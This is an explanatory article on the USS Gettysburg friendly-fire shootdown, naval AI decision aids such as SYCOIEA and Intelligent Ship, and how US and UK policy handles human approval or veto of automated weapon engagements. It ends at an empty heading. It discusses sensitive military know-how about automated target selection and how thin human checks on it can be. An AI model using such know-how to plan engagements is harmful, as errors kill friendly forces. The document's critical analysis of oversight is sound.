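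While the jets were returning, a new team took over in the operations room. The Washington Times (2025) reports that these operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. An aircraft that sent no friendly reply looked suspicious to them, although the fault that the previous team had dealt with all evening could have caused the missing reply.

Another source was Link 16, a data link through which aircraft automatically send their position and identity to ships. It was working again by the time of the shootdown, but investigators found that it had performed poorly for weeks. A third system, Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's track-sharing equipment, including problems with identification and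 with following the same object as other ships.

Radar coverage was also incomplete. Gettysburg had shut down part of its radar while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead had a radar fault.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one operator received a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. By his account, when the radar picked up the jet again, an operator identified it as an incoming missile. If he is right, the system or the crew lost the jet's identity when they lost its track, and the returning aircraft appeared to be a new contact.

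Eyer also says that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before a launch and blocks the missile if it gets a valid reply. This safeguard did not stop either launch, which he attributes to a software fault that sometimes delayed IFF replies inside the ship's computers. The safeguard therefore depended on the same replies that the operators were missing, so it could not catch their mistake.

Eyer wrote in early 2025, months before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. The investigation supports what he wrote about the IFF and Link 16 problems, but the published accounts of it do not confirm every step of his explanation.

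It is also unclear how much of the mistake began with the computer. The public record does not show whether one of the crew's doctrine rules classified the jets as missiles, whether the system recommended an engagement, or which mode it was in. In Eyer's account, an operator made the identification. Without the redacted passages, nobody outside the Navy can tell whether Hodges approved a plan from the computer or one his crew had put together from a faulty picture.

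### What other people knew

Others in the group had better information. The carrier's approach controllers had heard from the first jet, and its air wing had launched both jets and not yet recovered them. According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier said on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for the cruiser's team to notice.

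Eyer writes that another operator aboard Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar signals and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. He thinks that telling the captain aloud might have prevented the shootdown. Aboard Vincennes, crew members gave false reports aloud while the computer had the right altitude. A crew that relies only on spoken reports or only on the computer can therefore miss correct information.

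Investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but "failed to apply formal forceful backup", a finding quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Forceful backup means that a colleague who sees a mistake keeps pointing it out until the person in charge responds.

The criticism is fair, but more assertive sailors would solve only part of the problem. An operator who thinks IFF is working and sees an unknown track coming in has no reason to object. Most of the people who did have a reason were on another ship, and they had to notice the radio call, connect track GB121 with a particular jet and get through on a busy circuit. If a rule had required the cruiser to ask the carrier about any unknown track near its landing pattern, less would have depended on anyone's willingness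 to interrupt.

Objections mattered even more because the group used "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless a superior stops them. This works like veto mode, except that both parties are people. Gettysburg announced the engagement, and the shot went ahead because nobody countermanded it.

The cruiser fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first. The battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the group's admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral should have prevented the second shot, but that would have been difficult in 40 seconds unless someone was already comparing the cruiser's targets with the aircraft due to land.

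The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) reports that an officer supervising the landings told the carrier's captain what had happened, and that the captain immediately ordered all ships to abort any missiles in flight. According to TWZ's account of the investigation, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The public accounts don't make clear when the captain gave the order or whether Gettysburg received it.

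### What the captain decided

Hodges, his tactical action officer and the officer in charge of anti-aircraft warfare handled the two tracks from the cruiser. They treated the engagement as self-defence. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so an unknown track approaching the carrier seemed very likely to be a missile.

This belief and the belief that IFF was working supported each other. A simple calculation shows how. If a missile never sends a friendly reply, then:

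odds of a missile after no reply = odds before ÷ chance that a friendly jet shows no reply

The figures in the table are invented. In the middle column, the crew know that jets are still returning and think an approaching track is four times as likely to be a jet as a missile. In the last column, they think the jets have landed and that the track is 20 times as likely to be a missile as a jet.

| Friendly jets that show no reply | Chance of a missile if the crew know jets are returning | Chance of a missile if they think the jets have landed |
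|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 71% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 98% |

With these figures, a crew who wrongly think that the jets have landed and that IFF rarely fails are almost certain they face a missile. They are still 98% sure if they learn only that IFF fails half the time, and 96% sure if they learn only that jets are still returning. If they learn both facts, their confidence falls to 33%. A colleague who corrected only one of the two beliefs might therefore have barely changed the crew's assessment.

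Investigators judged Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything available to him. They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the operators that the jets were friendly.

Breaking Defense adds that investigators criticised people at several levels for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, although the operators might have trusted the equipment less if they had known how often it was failing. Not being told that a display is broken is a different problem from trusting it despite contrary evidence, and is easier to fix, for example by including IFF status in every watch handover.

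### Disagreement over blame

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but this does not fit the IFF and Link 16 faults that investigators described.

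Eyer feared that the Navy would hold one captain responsible and not fix the wider problems. He argues that the Navy delivered software with serious faults to Gettysburg and did not tell the crew about them. In his account, the faults delayed three kinds of message: IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages from aircraft, and reports from the operators who listen for radars. These apparently separate ways of recognising a friendly jet could then fail together because they passed through the same program.

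He also questions the decision to deploy the ship. Gettysburg completed the required training, but at a level he says would have counted as a failure in the 2000s. He thinks the Navy certified the ship anyway because it has too few cruisers.

The Navy has since accepted part of this argument. A senior officer said the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers, and the Navy reported spending more than $55 million after the incident to correct faults in Aegis. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and training, according to Air Force Times.

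Eyer describes several people who could have stopped the engagement, so he goes too far when he calls it inevitable. Hodges's crew could know that IFF was unreliable without understanding the software, because the watch officer's log recorded the failures. Investigators concluded that Hodges could have understood and reduced the risks from the equipment and from his crew's lack of proficiency.

But they also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond Hodges's control, had limited his options. Both parts of that judgement seem right. Hodges was responsible for knowing the state of his ship, but the Navy was also responsible for the software and for sending the group into combat after so little practice together. If the Navy only blamed him and didn't fix those problems, the next captain would have much the same picture and about as little time to question it.

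Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy has said it took action against those involved but has refused to give details.

### Evidence from outside the faulty picture

As in the 2003 Tornado shootdown, human approval added little because the person giving it relied on the same faulty picture as the system. Hodges had a tactical action officer, an anti-aircraft officer and a room full of operators, but they all believed the jets had landed, and they were all looking at tracks from the same computers.

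Several kinds of evidence could have helped Gettysburg's team, though some were more independent than others.

| Evidence | What it would have told the team | Did it depend on the cruiser's computers? |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier's approach controllers | The first jet was in contact and preparing to land | No, if they reported by voice |
| A count of aircraft launched and landed | Some friendly jets were still in the air | No |
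| The IFF failure log | A missing reply meant little | No |
| The jet's radar signals | The aircraft was an F/A-18 | Yes, because the operator reported them by button |
| The track's speed and height | It was flying slowly and fairly high for many anti-ship missiles | Yes, but on radar data, not IFF |

The approach controllers were the best source because they had been in contact with the first jet. The count of aircraft would have shown that the team's main assumption was false, although it would not have identified either track by itself. The carrier could also have sent the count well before 23:23, while nobody was yet under pressure to fire.

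Speed and height were weaker clues. The first jet was flying at about 154 m/s, compared with the 268 m/s estimated for Russia's Kalibr cruise missile in the earlier time budget. That difference should have been visible after a few radar sweeps. But missile speeds vary, and attack drones can be slower than a jet, so a crew might reasonably have decided that an odd speed didn't justify risking a hit on the carrier.

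Asking the carrier would also have taken time. If the track had been a missile flying at 268 m/s, it would have come 4 km closer during a 15-second radio exchange. Whether that would have left the crew enough time to respond depends on how far away the tracks were when they appeared, which the published accounts do not include. If not, the crew needed a shared list of returning aircraft and their expected routes before the tracks appeared.

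After the shootdown, the Navy started 15 training initiatives as well as repairing Aegis. Shukla reports that the group also sharply reduced its flying and adopted more restrictive missile-defence procedures. Both changes reduce the risk of friendly fire, but they also leave the ships with fewer fighters to defend them and less freedom to shoot at a real missile.

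## AI decision aids on warships since 2021

The crew of USS Gettysburg had a minute or two to decide what the approaching tracks were and whether to fire. Since 2021, several navies have tried or commissioned software meant to speed up such decisions by picking out dangerous tracks, ranking them and recommending a response. Navies and manufacturers have said a lot about the software's speed but very little about how well crews check its recommendations.

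### STARTLE and SYCOIEA at Formidable Shield

In May 2021, the Royal Navy tested two programs, STARTLE and SYCOIEA, aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster. The ships were taking part in Formidable Shield, a three-week exercise off the Hebrides in which NATO warships practise against live missile targets. A third British ship, HMS Argyll, was there to test upgraded software and tactics for her existing radar and missiles.

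STARTLE, made by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and alerts operators to possible threats. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers reports that the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gave Roke a £1 million contract to develop it. The design imitates conditioned fear in mammals, which learn to react quickly to signs of danger.

SYCOIEA, developed for Dstl by the technology company CGI and others, evaluates threats and recommends weapons. The operator can accept or veto its recommendations, depending on the mode (Cooke and Tate, *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, 2023). The published accounts of the exercise don't record which mode the ships used.

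The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that the decision aid SYCOIEA helps a team identify incoming missiles and choose a weapon faster than even the most experienced operator could. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, aboard HMS Lancaster, said he had identified missile threats more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The article gives no times, so the size of the gain is unknown.

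Some missiles in the exercise flew just above the water at twice the speed of sound, or about 680 m/s. Under the assumptions of the earlier time budget, an operator would have about 9 seconds to judge a plan against one of these missiles. If software cut tracking and planning from 15 seconds to 5, the operator would have about 19 seconds, but the crew could also use the extra 10 seconds to fire sooner. The government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* (2021), lists faster engagements among the benefits and does not mention more time for checking.

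Despite that title, Roke says STARTLE had already been through a successful sea trial. The 2021 exercise added live missiles, which tested the software with real radar data and a real crew. However, people at a missile-defence exercise expect missiles, so an aid that labelled every fast, approaching object a missile might do well there and still make the same mistake as the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg.

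No published account of the exercise reports how many recommendations SYCOIEA made, how many were wrong, or how many the operators rejected. Dstl may have some of these figures. The exercise let it evaluate the programs' performance and gather live data to refine them, according to Scott's report for the defence publisher Janes, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*.

Neither program appears to have entered service. Roke said that lessons from the exercise would support a deployable version of STARTLE, but it does not seem to have announced one. CGI (2022) still listed SYCOIEA in an overview of its work in January 2022, and Cooke and Tate described it in 2023 as a "research demonstrator". By then its developers had extended SYCOIEA from air defence to surface ships and submarines.

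Royal Navy crews already have some computer help with weapon assignment. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's procurement agency, lists it among the functions of the Navy's current combat management system. BAE Systems says in *INTeACT Combat Management System* that its system is in use on 20 of the Navy's front-line platforms. To justify replacing these functions with SYCOIEA, the Navy would need to know whether crews make better decisions with it than with their current tools.

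### Several programs and five officers

Dstl used SYCOIEA again in Intelligent Ship, a research project on how several AI programs and people might share command of a warship. The second phase, which ended in 2022, brought together programs from different suppliers in a simulated operations room.

| Program | Job |
|---|---|
| SYCOIEA | Ranks threats and recommends responses |
| TacNav | Plans a safe course, and can turn the ship to give weapons a clear field of fire |
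| Red Mirror | Predicts what the enemy will do next |
| ACE | Manages power and propulsion |
| IBIS | Recommends which damage to repair first |
| AFPO | Tests plans and warns when events depart from them |
| CIAO | Chooses between conflicting advice from other programs |

Dstl's military advisers, who were experienced naval officers, played the commanding officer, air-warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. The fictional mission was set in the English Channel, where an enemy was blockading merchant ships. The officers' ship went ahead of a British carrier group to gather information and later had to defend itself against air attack and deal with damage.

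Tate, Purvis and colleagues, in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* (2022), describe two ways for programs to advise officers. In the stand-alone arrangement, each program advised an officer, and the officers passed information between programs. In the networked arrangement, the programs exchanged information directly and advised the officers as a group.

Suppose SYCOIEA recommends that the ship turn to give a missile launcher a clear shot. In the stand-alone arrangement, the air-warfare officer sees the recommendation and asks the officer of the watch whether the turn is safe. In the networked arrangement, SYCOIEA can send the request to TacNav, which checks for nearby ships, while ACE checks whether the engines can deliver the necessary power. The networked arrangement is probably faster, but it gives the officers less reason to discuss the turn.

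### When the programs disagree

SYCOIEA and TacNav can easily recommend different courses, because SYCOIEA is designed to stop missiles and TacNav is designed to avoid collisions. CIAO resolved such conflicts. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties for its choices. A display called IRIS showed operators information about the mission and the ship's systems.

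An arbitration program has to balance missile defence against the risk of collision. In an invented example, turning to port gives the ship an 85% chance of stopping a missile but a 10% chance of hitting a merchant ship. Holding course gives a 75% chance of stopping the missile and a 1% chance of a collision.

| | Turn to port | Hold course |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the missile | 85% | 75% |
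| Chance of avoiding a collision | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of both | 76.5% | 74.3% |
| Chance of both if the collision risk in the turn is really 15% | 72.3% | 74.3% |

A program that maximises the chance of avoiding both accidents would recommend the turn, but that chance is only about two percentage points higher than if the ship holds course. If the program's traffic estimate were slightly too low, holding course would be better. An officer who saw only "turn to port" would not know that the choice was close or that it depended on the collision estimate. The officer of the watch might have the best information about that estimate from looking out of the window. The program also treats the two accidents as equally bad, which a captain may not.

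This kind of arbitration deals with conflicts between goals and does not provide a second opinion on whether a track is hostile. Cooke and Tate write that most areas had only one program, so there was nothing to compare its advice with, except in navigation. If SYCOIEA misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile, CIAO could choose the best course for shooting it down without any program checking the identification. The Dutch design described earlier provides a second opinion because the officer and the computer identify each track separately.

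In the project's third phase, the team considered using several arbitration programs at different levels, with one at the top to manage the others. According to Tate and Cooke's *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (2024), the team weighed four methods: fixed rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning and Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new data. The team judged them by how quickly they had to work, how complex the decision was and how explainable the result had to be. Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect, but someone has to anticipate each conflict and write a rule for it.

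### What the evaluations found

Dstl held four evaluation events during the second phase. In the last one, the officers completed five runs, some with the networked programs and some with the stand-alone ones. They answered questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust after each part of the mission.

The officers felt less rushed when the programs were networked, and may also have found the work less mentally demanding. Tate and colleagues report that these effects were clearest in air defence and damage control. But earlier in the mission, when the officers planned their entry into the area and encountered the first enemy units, networking seemed to reduce their situation awareness, and their trust fell.

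Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative". Few officers took part, they had little training on the programs, and none of them swapped roles. The officers also did the networked runs first, so they knew the scenario better by the stand-alone runs. This could explain why their situation awareness improved.

Practice is less likely to explain the difference in time pressure. It would normally have made the later, stand-alone runs feel less rushed, but the officers reported feeling more rushed in them. The evidence that networking helped is therefore somewhat more convincing than the evidence that it did harm, though five runs are too few to settle either question.

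If the programs make the plan without the officers, the officers may enter the battle knowing less about why the ship is where it is and the assumptions behind the plan. The time they save in air defence would then be less useful, because they would know less when checking the next recommendation.

The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Cooke and Tate report it as a fall in "propensity to trust", which the questionnaire measured with general statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". The officers may therefore have become warier of automation as a whole. Whether that is a good result depends on how many mistakes the programs made, and the published results do not include a count.

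The officers also generally talked to each other less when the programs were networked. In the first two evaluations, they had often used voice messages to confirm that the system was working, because it gave little sign that it had received a task. CGI built a dashboard to show this, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside the other programs during the final evaluation.

Tate and Cooke describe an officer who could not always tell whether a program had failed to find a course of action or was still calculating. In air defence, that officer would not know whether to wait for a plan or start making one by hand. A status message would help, and would be much easier to provide than an explanation of the whole plan.

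Dstl also tested how predictable the ship was to an enemy. A program called Blue Mirror predicted the ship's changes of course from what an opponent could observe, and was right between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on how precise the prediction had to be. Random guesses would be right about 11% of the time for a 40-degree sector and 3% for a 10-degree one. Automation can therefore be predictable, like the manual tactics that Thoms criticised. The ship was probably predictable partly because TacNav followed the international rules for avoiding collisions, which a captain might ignore in battle.

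The team decided not to compare Intelligent Ship with the Navy's current system, because operators would have had years of practice on the current system and only a few days on the new one, and because the new programs were immature. This was reasonable for an early experiment, but the evaluations compared two versions of Intelligent Ship with each other, so they cannot show whether either would be better than an existing operations room.

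The third phase started from the needs of an air-defence team rather than a collection of existing programs. *Intelligent Ship Phase 3*, the government's invitation to suppliers, called for a new round of simulated evaluations with human operators. Tate and Cooke's end-of-project account describes the resulting team design but gives no figures for how well operators performed.

They also warn that crews on future ships may not always be able to fall back on manual control, because the systems may be too complex or the crew too small. An operator who rejected every plan from the computer might then have no practical way to fight the ship, so the crew would need to be able to change a plan or ask for another one, as well as reject it.

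### Larger systems in development

The United States, France and Germany each have a project that would give software a larger part in planning at sea.

| System | What the software proposes | What the human must do | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Integrated Combat System | A joint response by a group of ships | Decide, with help from the software | A concept in February 2023 |
| Naval Group's next-generation SETIS | How to identify and engage threats | Not specified for engagements | Advertised in October 2026 |
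| Germany's GhostPlay@Sea | Tactics for crewed and uncrewed units | Not specified | Research, with a first test off Denmark |

The US Navy wants to replace the separate combat systems on its ships with a common set of software, the Integrated Combat System. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, said that systems on different ships would jointly determine the best course of action from the ships' locations, weapon stocks and other factors, and that decision aids would then help people act on it quickly (Eckstein, 2023, *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'*). He expected the concept to become a formal programme within two or three years.

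Planning for a whole group of ships could save weapons, but it would make the plan harder for each captain to check. Suppose the plan tells a cruiser to shoot at a missile heading for a destroyer, because the destroyer is running low on interceptors. To judge this, the cruiser's captain needs to know the destroyer's stocks and trust its track of the missile. Refusing may leave the destroyer undefended unless the software can replan at once. Thoms's fighter planner had the same unresolved problem.

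The US Navy's current Aegis system is also gaining AI functions, but at an earlier stage of the process. Chomsky, in *Lockheed Martin advances AI-enabled Aegis system to counter drone threats*, reports the manufacturer's claim that the system learns from operational data to improve detection and tracking. An officer approving an engagement plan would see the resulting tracks but might not know how the software produced them.

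The French shipbuilder Naval Group is developing a new version of SETIS, its combat management system. According to Naval News' *Inside Naval Group’s Next-Gen SETIS Combat Management System* (2026), AI programs will help classify and identify tracks, look for unusual behaviour and recommend how to engage threats. The article uses the phrase "human in the loop" in describing the response to cyberattacks, but does not explain what an operator must do before the ship fires. It gives no date for entry into service.

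To detect unusual behaviour, software compares a track with normal traffic in the area. This might have helped the crew of Vincennes recognise Iran Air 655 as an airliner. But the flight was late, so software that relied heavily on the timetable might have marked it as unusual. An officer would need to know what had caused the alert, since a late airliner is far more common than an attack.

Naval Group also says that crews will be able to install new threat algorithms at sea without restarting the system or going through a long requalification. These updates could help a ship respond to a new kind of drone within days. They could also change which tracks the software classifies as dangerous after the crew have finished training, so operators would have to relearn when to doubt it, perhaps while on operations.

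Monroy (2026) reports in *First test* that the partners in GhostPlay@Sea include the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, the AI company 21strategies and a NATO centre for operations in shallow waters, with Atlas Elektronik leading for industry. They ran more than 5,000 simulations to study tactics for using uncrewed boats, reconnaissance drones and attack drones with crewed units. The partners say the AI worked out for itself which targets to attack first, and usually began with armed speedboats.

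The simulations also showed a purely defensive approach often failing and an early, coordinated attack succeeding much more often. This result may not hold at sea. If the simulated defenders already know which boats are hostile, they can attack early without attacking a harmless boat by mistake, but a real crew must first identify the hostile boats. When a speedboat approaches at 40 knots, a crew that attacks at 10 km instead of 4 km loses almost five minutes in which the boat might turn away or answer the radio.

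The partners presented their results in Berlin in early November 2026 and said that a first test had taken place off Denmark. Monroy writes that it is unclear which technology they tested. The partners did not explain which decisions the AI would eventually make alone. The test shows that the project has moved beyond simulation in some form, but not how an officer would check an AI-designed attack.

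### What a destroyer's crew would need

In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (July 2026), Babick thinks that an executive officer, a ship's second-in-command, should expect AI to be "bounded, transparent, and resilient" but also be ready for times when it is not. Sailors need to trust it enough to use it while still thinking for themselves. Many will be tired, since they may work six hours on and six hours off for weeks.

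Babick insists most firmly that the software run on the ship's own computers, because an enemy can jam a satellite link and a ship may have to stop transmitting to avoid revealing its position. STARTLE and SYCOIEA were installed in the ships' own command systems, which partly meets this demand. Losing a link is a harder problem for the Integrated Combat System, because a plan for several ships is only as current as the last data they exchanged. If the cruiser in the earlier example loses its link, the destroyer may depend on a shot that the cruiser never fires.

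GhostPlay@Sea's programs coordinate among themselves and can reportedly keep a formation working when communications are limited. This can remove the human check, because an officer cannot approve a plan in time if it arrives only after the link returns. A navy would have to decide beforehand whether uncrewed vessels should stop attacking or continue under existing orders if the link is lost. A crewed ship can stay in approval mode without an outside connection because an officer is on board.

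Babick wants a maintenance aid to show the history behind a recommendation and the model's confidence level. Roke describes STARTLE as explainable but has not published a test of whether its explanations help sailors reject false alerts. Judging by the laboratory experiments, a track's history would help most if the operator could compare it with a separate source, such as a radio report.

The uses that Babick considers most promising include spotting recurring engine faults, summarising logs and finding the right instructions during a fire, all of which are less dangerous than weapon assignment. An engineer who doubts an AI's diagnosis can often inspect the engine, and the crew can check a summary against the original log. A crew could therefore learn the software's weaknesses on these tasks with less risk, although good performance on engine logs would not show that the same software could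 identify aircraft.

### How to count the bad plans that crews catch

Live-fire exercises produce too few recommendations to measure how often crews catch a bad plan. If an aid made ten recommendations in an exercise and all were sound, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. Even if some of the ten were bad, there would be too few to judge how well the crew catches them. If one recommendation in 50 is bad, the aid would have to make about 1,000 before a navy could expect to see 20 bad ones.

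Inserting wrong plans into simulator exercises, as suggested earlier, would work better, and Dstl already had most of what it needed. Its laboratory could make synchronised recordings of each officer's screen and voice. By the last two evaluations, the team had divided the mission into repeatable parts of about half an hour, and the suppliers were on hand to introduce faults. Dstl could have given some crews an air-defence plan aimed at a friendly aircraft, then recorded who noticed, how long it took and whether the others listened. Running the same test with networked and stand-alone programs would show whether the networking that saved time also led crews to miss more errors.

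A test of operators' judgement would need many more than five officers, and preferably ordinary ships' crews. Cooke and Tate note that the advisers were experienced and knew a lot about new technology, so younger sailors might respond differently. The crews would also need enough practice with the software for the test to measure their judgement rather than their unfamiliarity with the screens.

The test would also need lower-quality, more realistic data. Cooke and Tate recommended more realistic data for the next phase, along with more threats and deliberate failures of important components, but Tate and Cooke report at the end of the project that the experiments still had not used realistic data. A navy could recreate the evening of the Gettysburg shootdown in a simulator with a new aid to see whether the crew accept a recommendation to fire.

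## What military rules require of the person who approves

A navy that puts an automated planner on a warship has to follow rules about who may decide to use force. In the United States, these rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

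The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 version again left the term undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. The US government had said in 2018 that the word was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That flexibility is reasonable on a frigate, where an officer should not have to approve each radar echo, but it makes it hard to show that a system has broken the standard.

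A person can exercise "judgment" without approving each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

### Who selects the target

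The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The computer may find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. A planner in approval mode fits this description.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive calls such a weapon operator-supervised if its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", as in veto mode.

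The definitions set no minimum time for the operator's decision and do not specify what the operator must look at. An operator who accepts every plan without reading it could therefore still count as having selected the targets.

The definition of a specific group covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. An officer who approves a plan against six missiles on the screen has selected those six. An Aegis doctrine rule to fire at any low, fast track from a certain direction describes only a class of targets, so a ship that fires automatically under the rule is using an autonomous weapon, even though its crew wrote the rule. The Dutch "human-approved" mode that acts when a countdown ends would also be autonomous, despite its name.

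### The exception for crewed ships

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one. These systems may select materiel, such as missiles, as targets, but not people. A destroyer can therefore have a missile defence in veto mode without the senior review.

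The exemption removes a check that directly affects the operator. In the senior review, officials must verify that controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. For ship defence, the military service that wants the weapon verifies this instead. The service must still test the system realistically, review its legality and certify that it has trained the operators.

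The exemption also depends on how the designers intend the crew to use the system. A system built to stop missiles keeps its exemption even if it mistakes a fighter for a missile. The directive treats the result as an "unintended engagement" and requires the services to reduce the chance of such events to an acceptable level. It also states that this does not mean minimizing the risk by never firing.

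In 2023 the Department of Defense broadened the exemption, which had covered only "onboard defense of manned platforms", to include "networked defense". The addition suits a cruiser that protects a carrier using tracks from several ships and aircraft, as USS Gettysburg was supposed to do. It also means that the supervising operator may be relying on another ship's identification.

### A revision due in September 2026

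The 2023 version otherwise changed little. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the sentence on human judgement stayed the same.

The rules may change more substantially. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. Congress may also act. LawAI reports that drafts of the 2027 defence bill contain provisions on autonomous weapons.

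Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to the Secretary of Defense. Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the revision compressed testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Office of Senator Gallego lists his six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from AI-enabled systems. That is the right question to ask about air defence after the Patriot shootdowns and Gettysburg, but better wording on judgement would answer only part of it, because Gettysburg's crew also needed working IFF.

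Another dispute concerns what counts as a weapon. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a navy might argue that it does not cover separate planning software that only gives advice. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and commands other weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. Even under CSIS's definition, planning software would count as an autonomous weapon only if it could engage targets without further action by an operator. Software that only recommends actions would not count, even if officers rarely refused its recommendations.

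### British policy

The UK has no equally detailed public directive. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the system in real time or control it through limits they set beforehand, and they remain responsible for the outcome in both cases.

The British term "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels". The British policy is more explicit that setting a system's limits can itself be the human involvement, while the American policy is clearer about categories. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. A British officer in veto mode would therefore find it harder than an American one to tell from the policy which kind of system the ship was using.

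### Forty-six seconds to accept, two seconds to veto

Under the earlier time budget, one officer on a frigate would have 46 seconds to accept a plan against a slow missile, and another would have about 2 seconds to veto a plan against a fast one. The US directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

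| Duty | 46 seconds to accept | 2 seconds to veto | What has to happen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the target | The officer can judge the track and refuse it | The system has already selected it | The captain chooses the mode, and the crew set the conditions for firing |
| Follow the rules of engagement | The officer can compare the track with rules learned earlier | The officer can act only on a simple instruction, such as an order to hold fire | Commanders write rules that suit the area, and the crew turn them into settings |
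| Allow for the system's limits | The officer can look for known weaknesses | The officer can react only to an obvious warning sign | Testers find the weaknesses, and trainers teach them |
| Stop a wrong engagement | The officer withholds approval | The officer must already be suspicious | Designers provide a fast way to stop |

The first officer could exercise real judgement about one target by checking the track's speed and height and asking whether any friendly aircraft are due, and could refuse the plan. The officer could not find out in 46 seconds whether the classifier confuses descending jets with missiles, or how the planner estimated its chance of success. If four missiles arrived together, the officer might have time only to look for a friendly aircraft among the targets.

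The second officer has two seconds, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to read an unfamiliar track and decide whether to press it. The officer could stop the system if a colleague had just shouted that a helicopter was in the way. For this officer, appropriate care mostly means being at the console, knowing which mode the system is in and having a hand near the control.

The second system may not count as operator-supervised, because that requires the operator to be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the ship can destroy its own interceptor in flight, the 5.6 seconds of flight in the earlier budget give the operator nearly 8 seconds in total. If it cannot, the navy would have to argue that 2 seconds is enough. If that argument failed, the weapon would lose its exemption and need the senior review. The directive also requires a system that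 cannot complete an engagement as intended to stop or ask for more operator input, but this would not help much because the operator would have no time to provide any.

Settings can therefore prevent more wrong engagements than the second officer can. In an invented example, 400 friendly aircraft pass a ship in automatic mode during a deployment and one in 100 matches its rule for firing, so the system wrongly engages four on average. An officer who stopped one in ten of these engagements would reduce the average to 3.6. A tighter rule that only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 matched would reduce it to 0.4 without any veto. But a tighter rule might also miss some missiles, so someone has to use test results to weigh the two risks before an attack.

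The people who buy the system may not have clear instructions for this earlier work. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI project through the Pentagon's process for buying software. They found the controls on human oversight scattered across supplementary documents and missing from the ones project offices mainly use, so each office has to interpret the controls for itself. Because the project was hypothetical, the study does not show how often real offices make mistakes.

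### Has human control become nominal?

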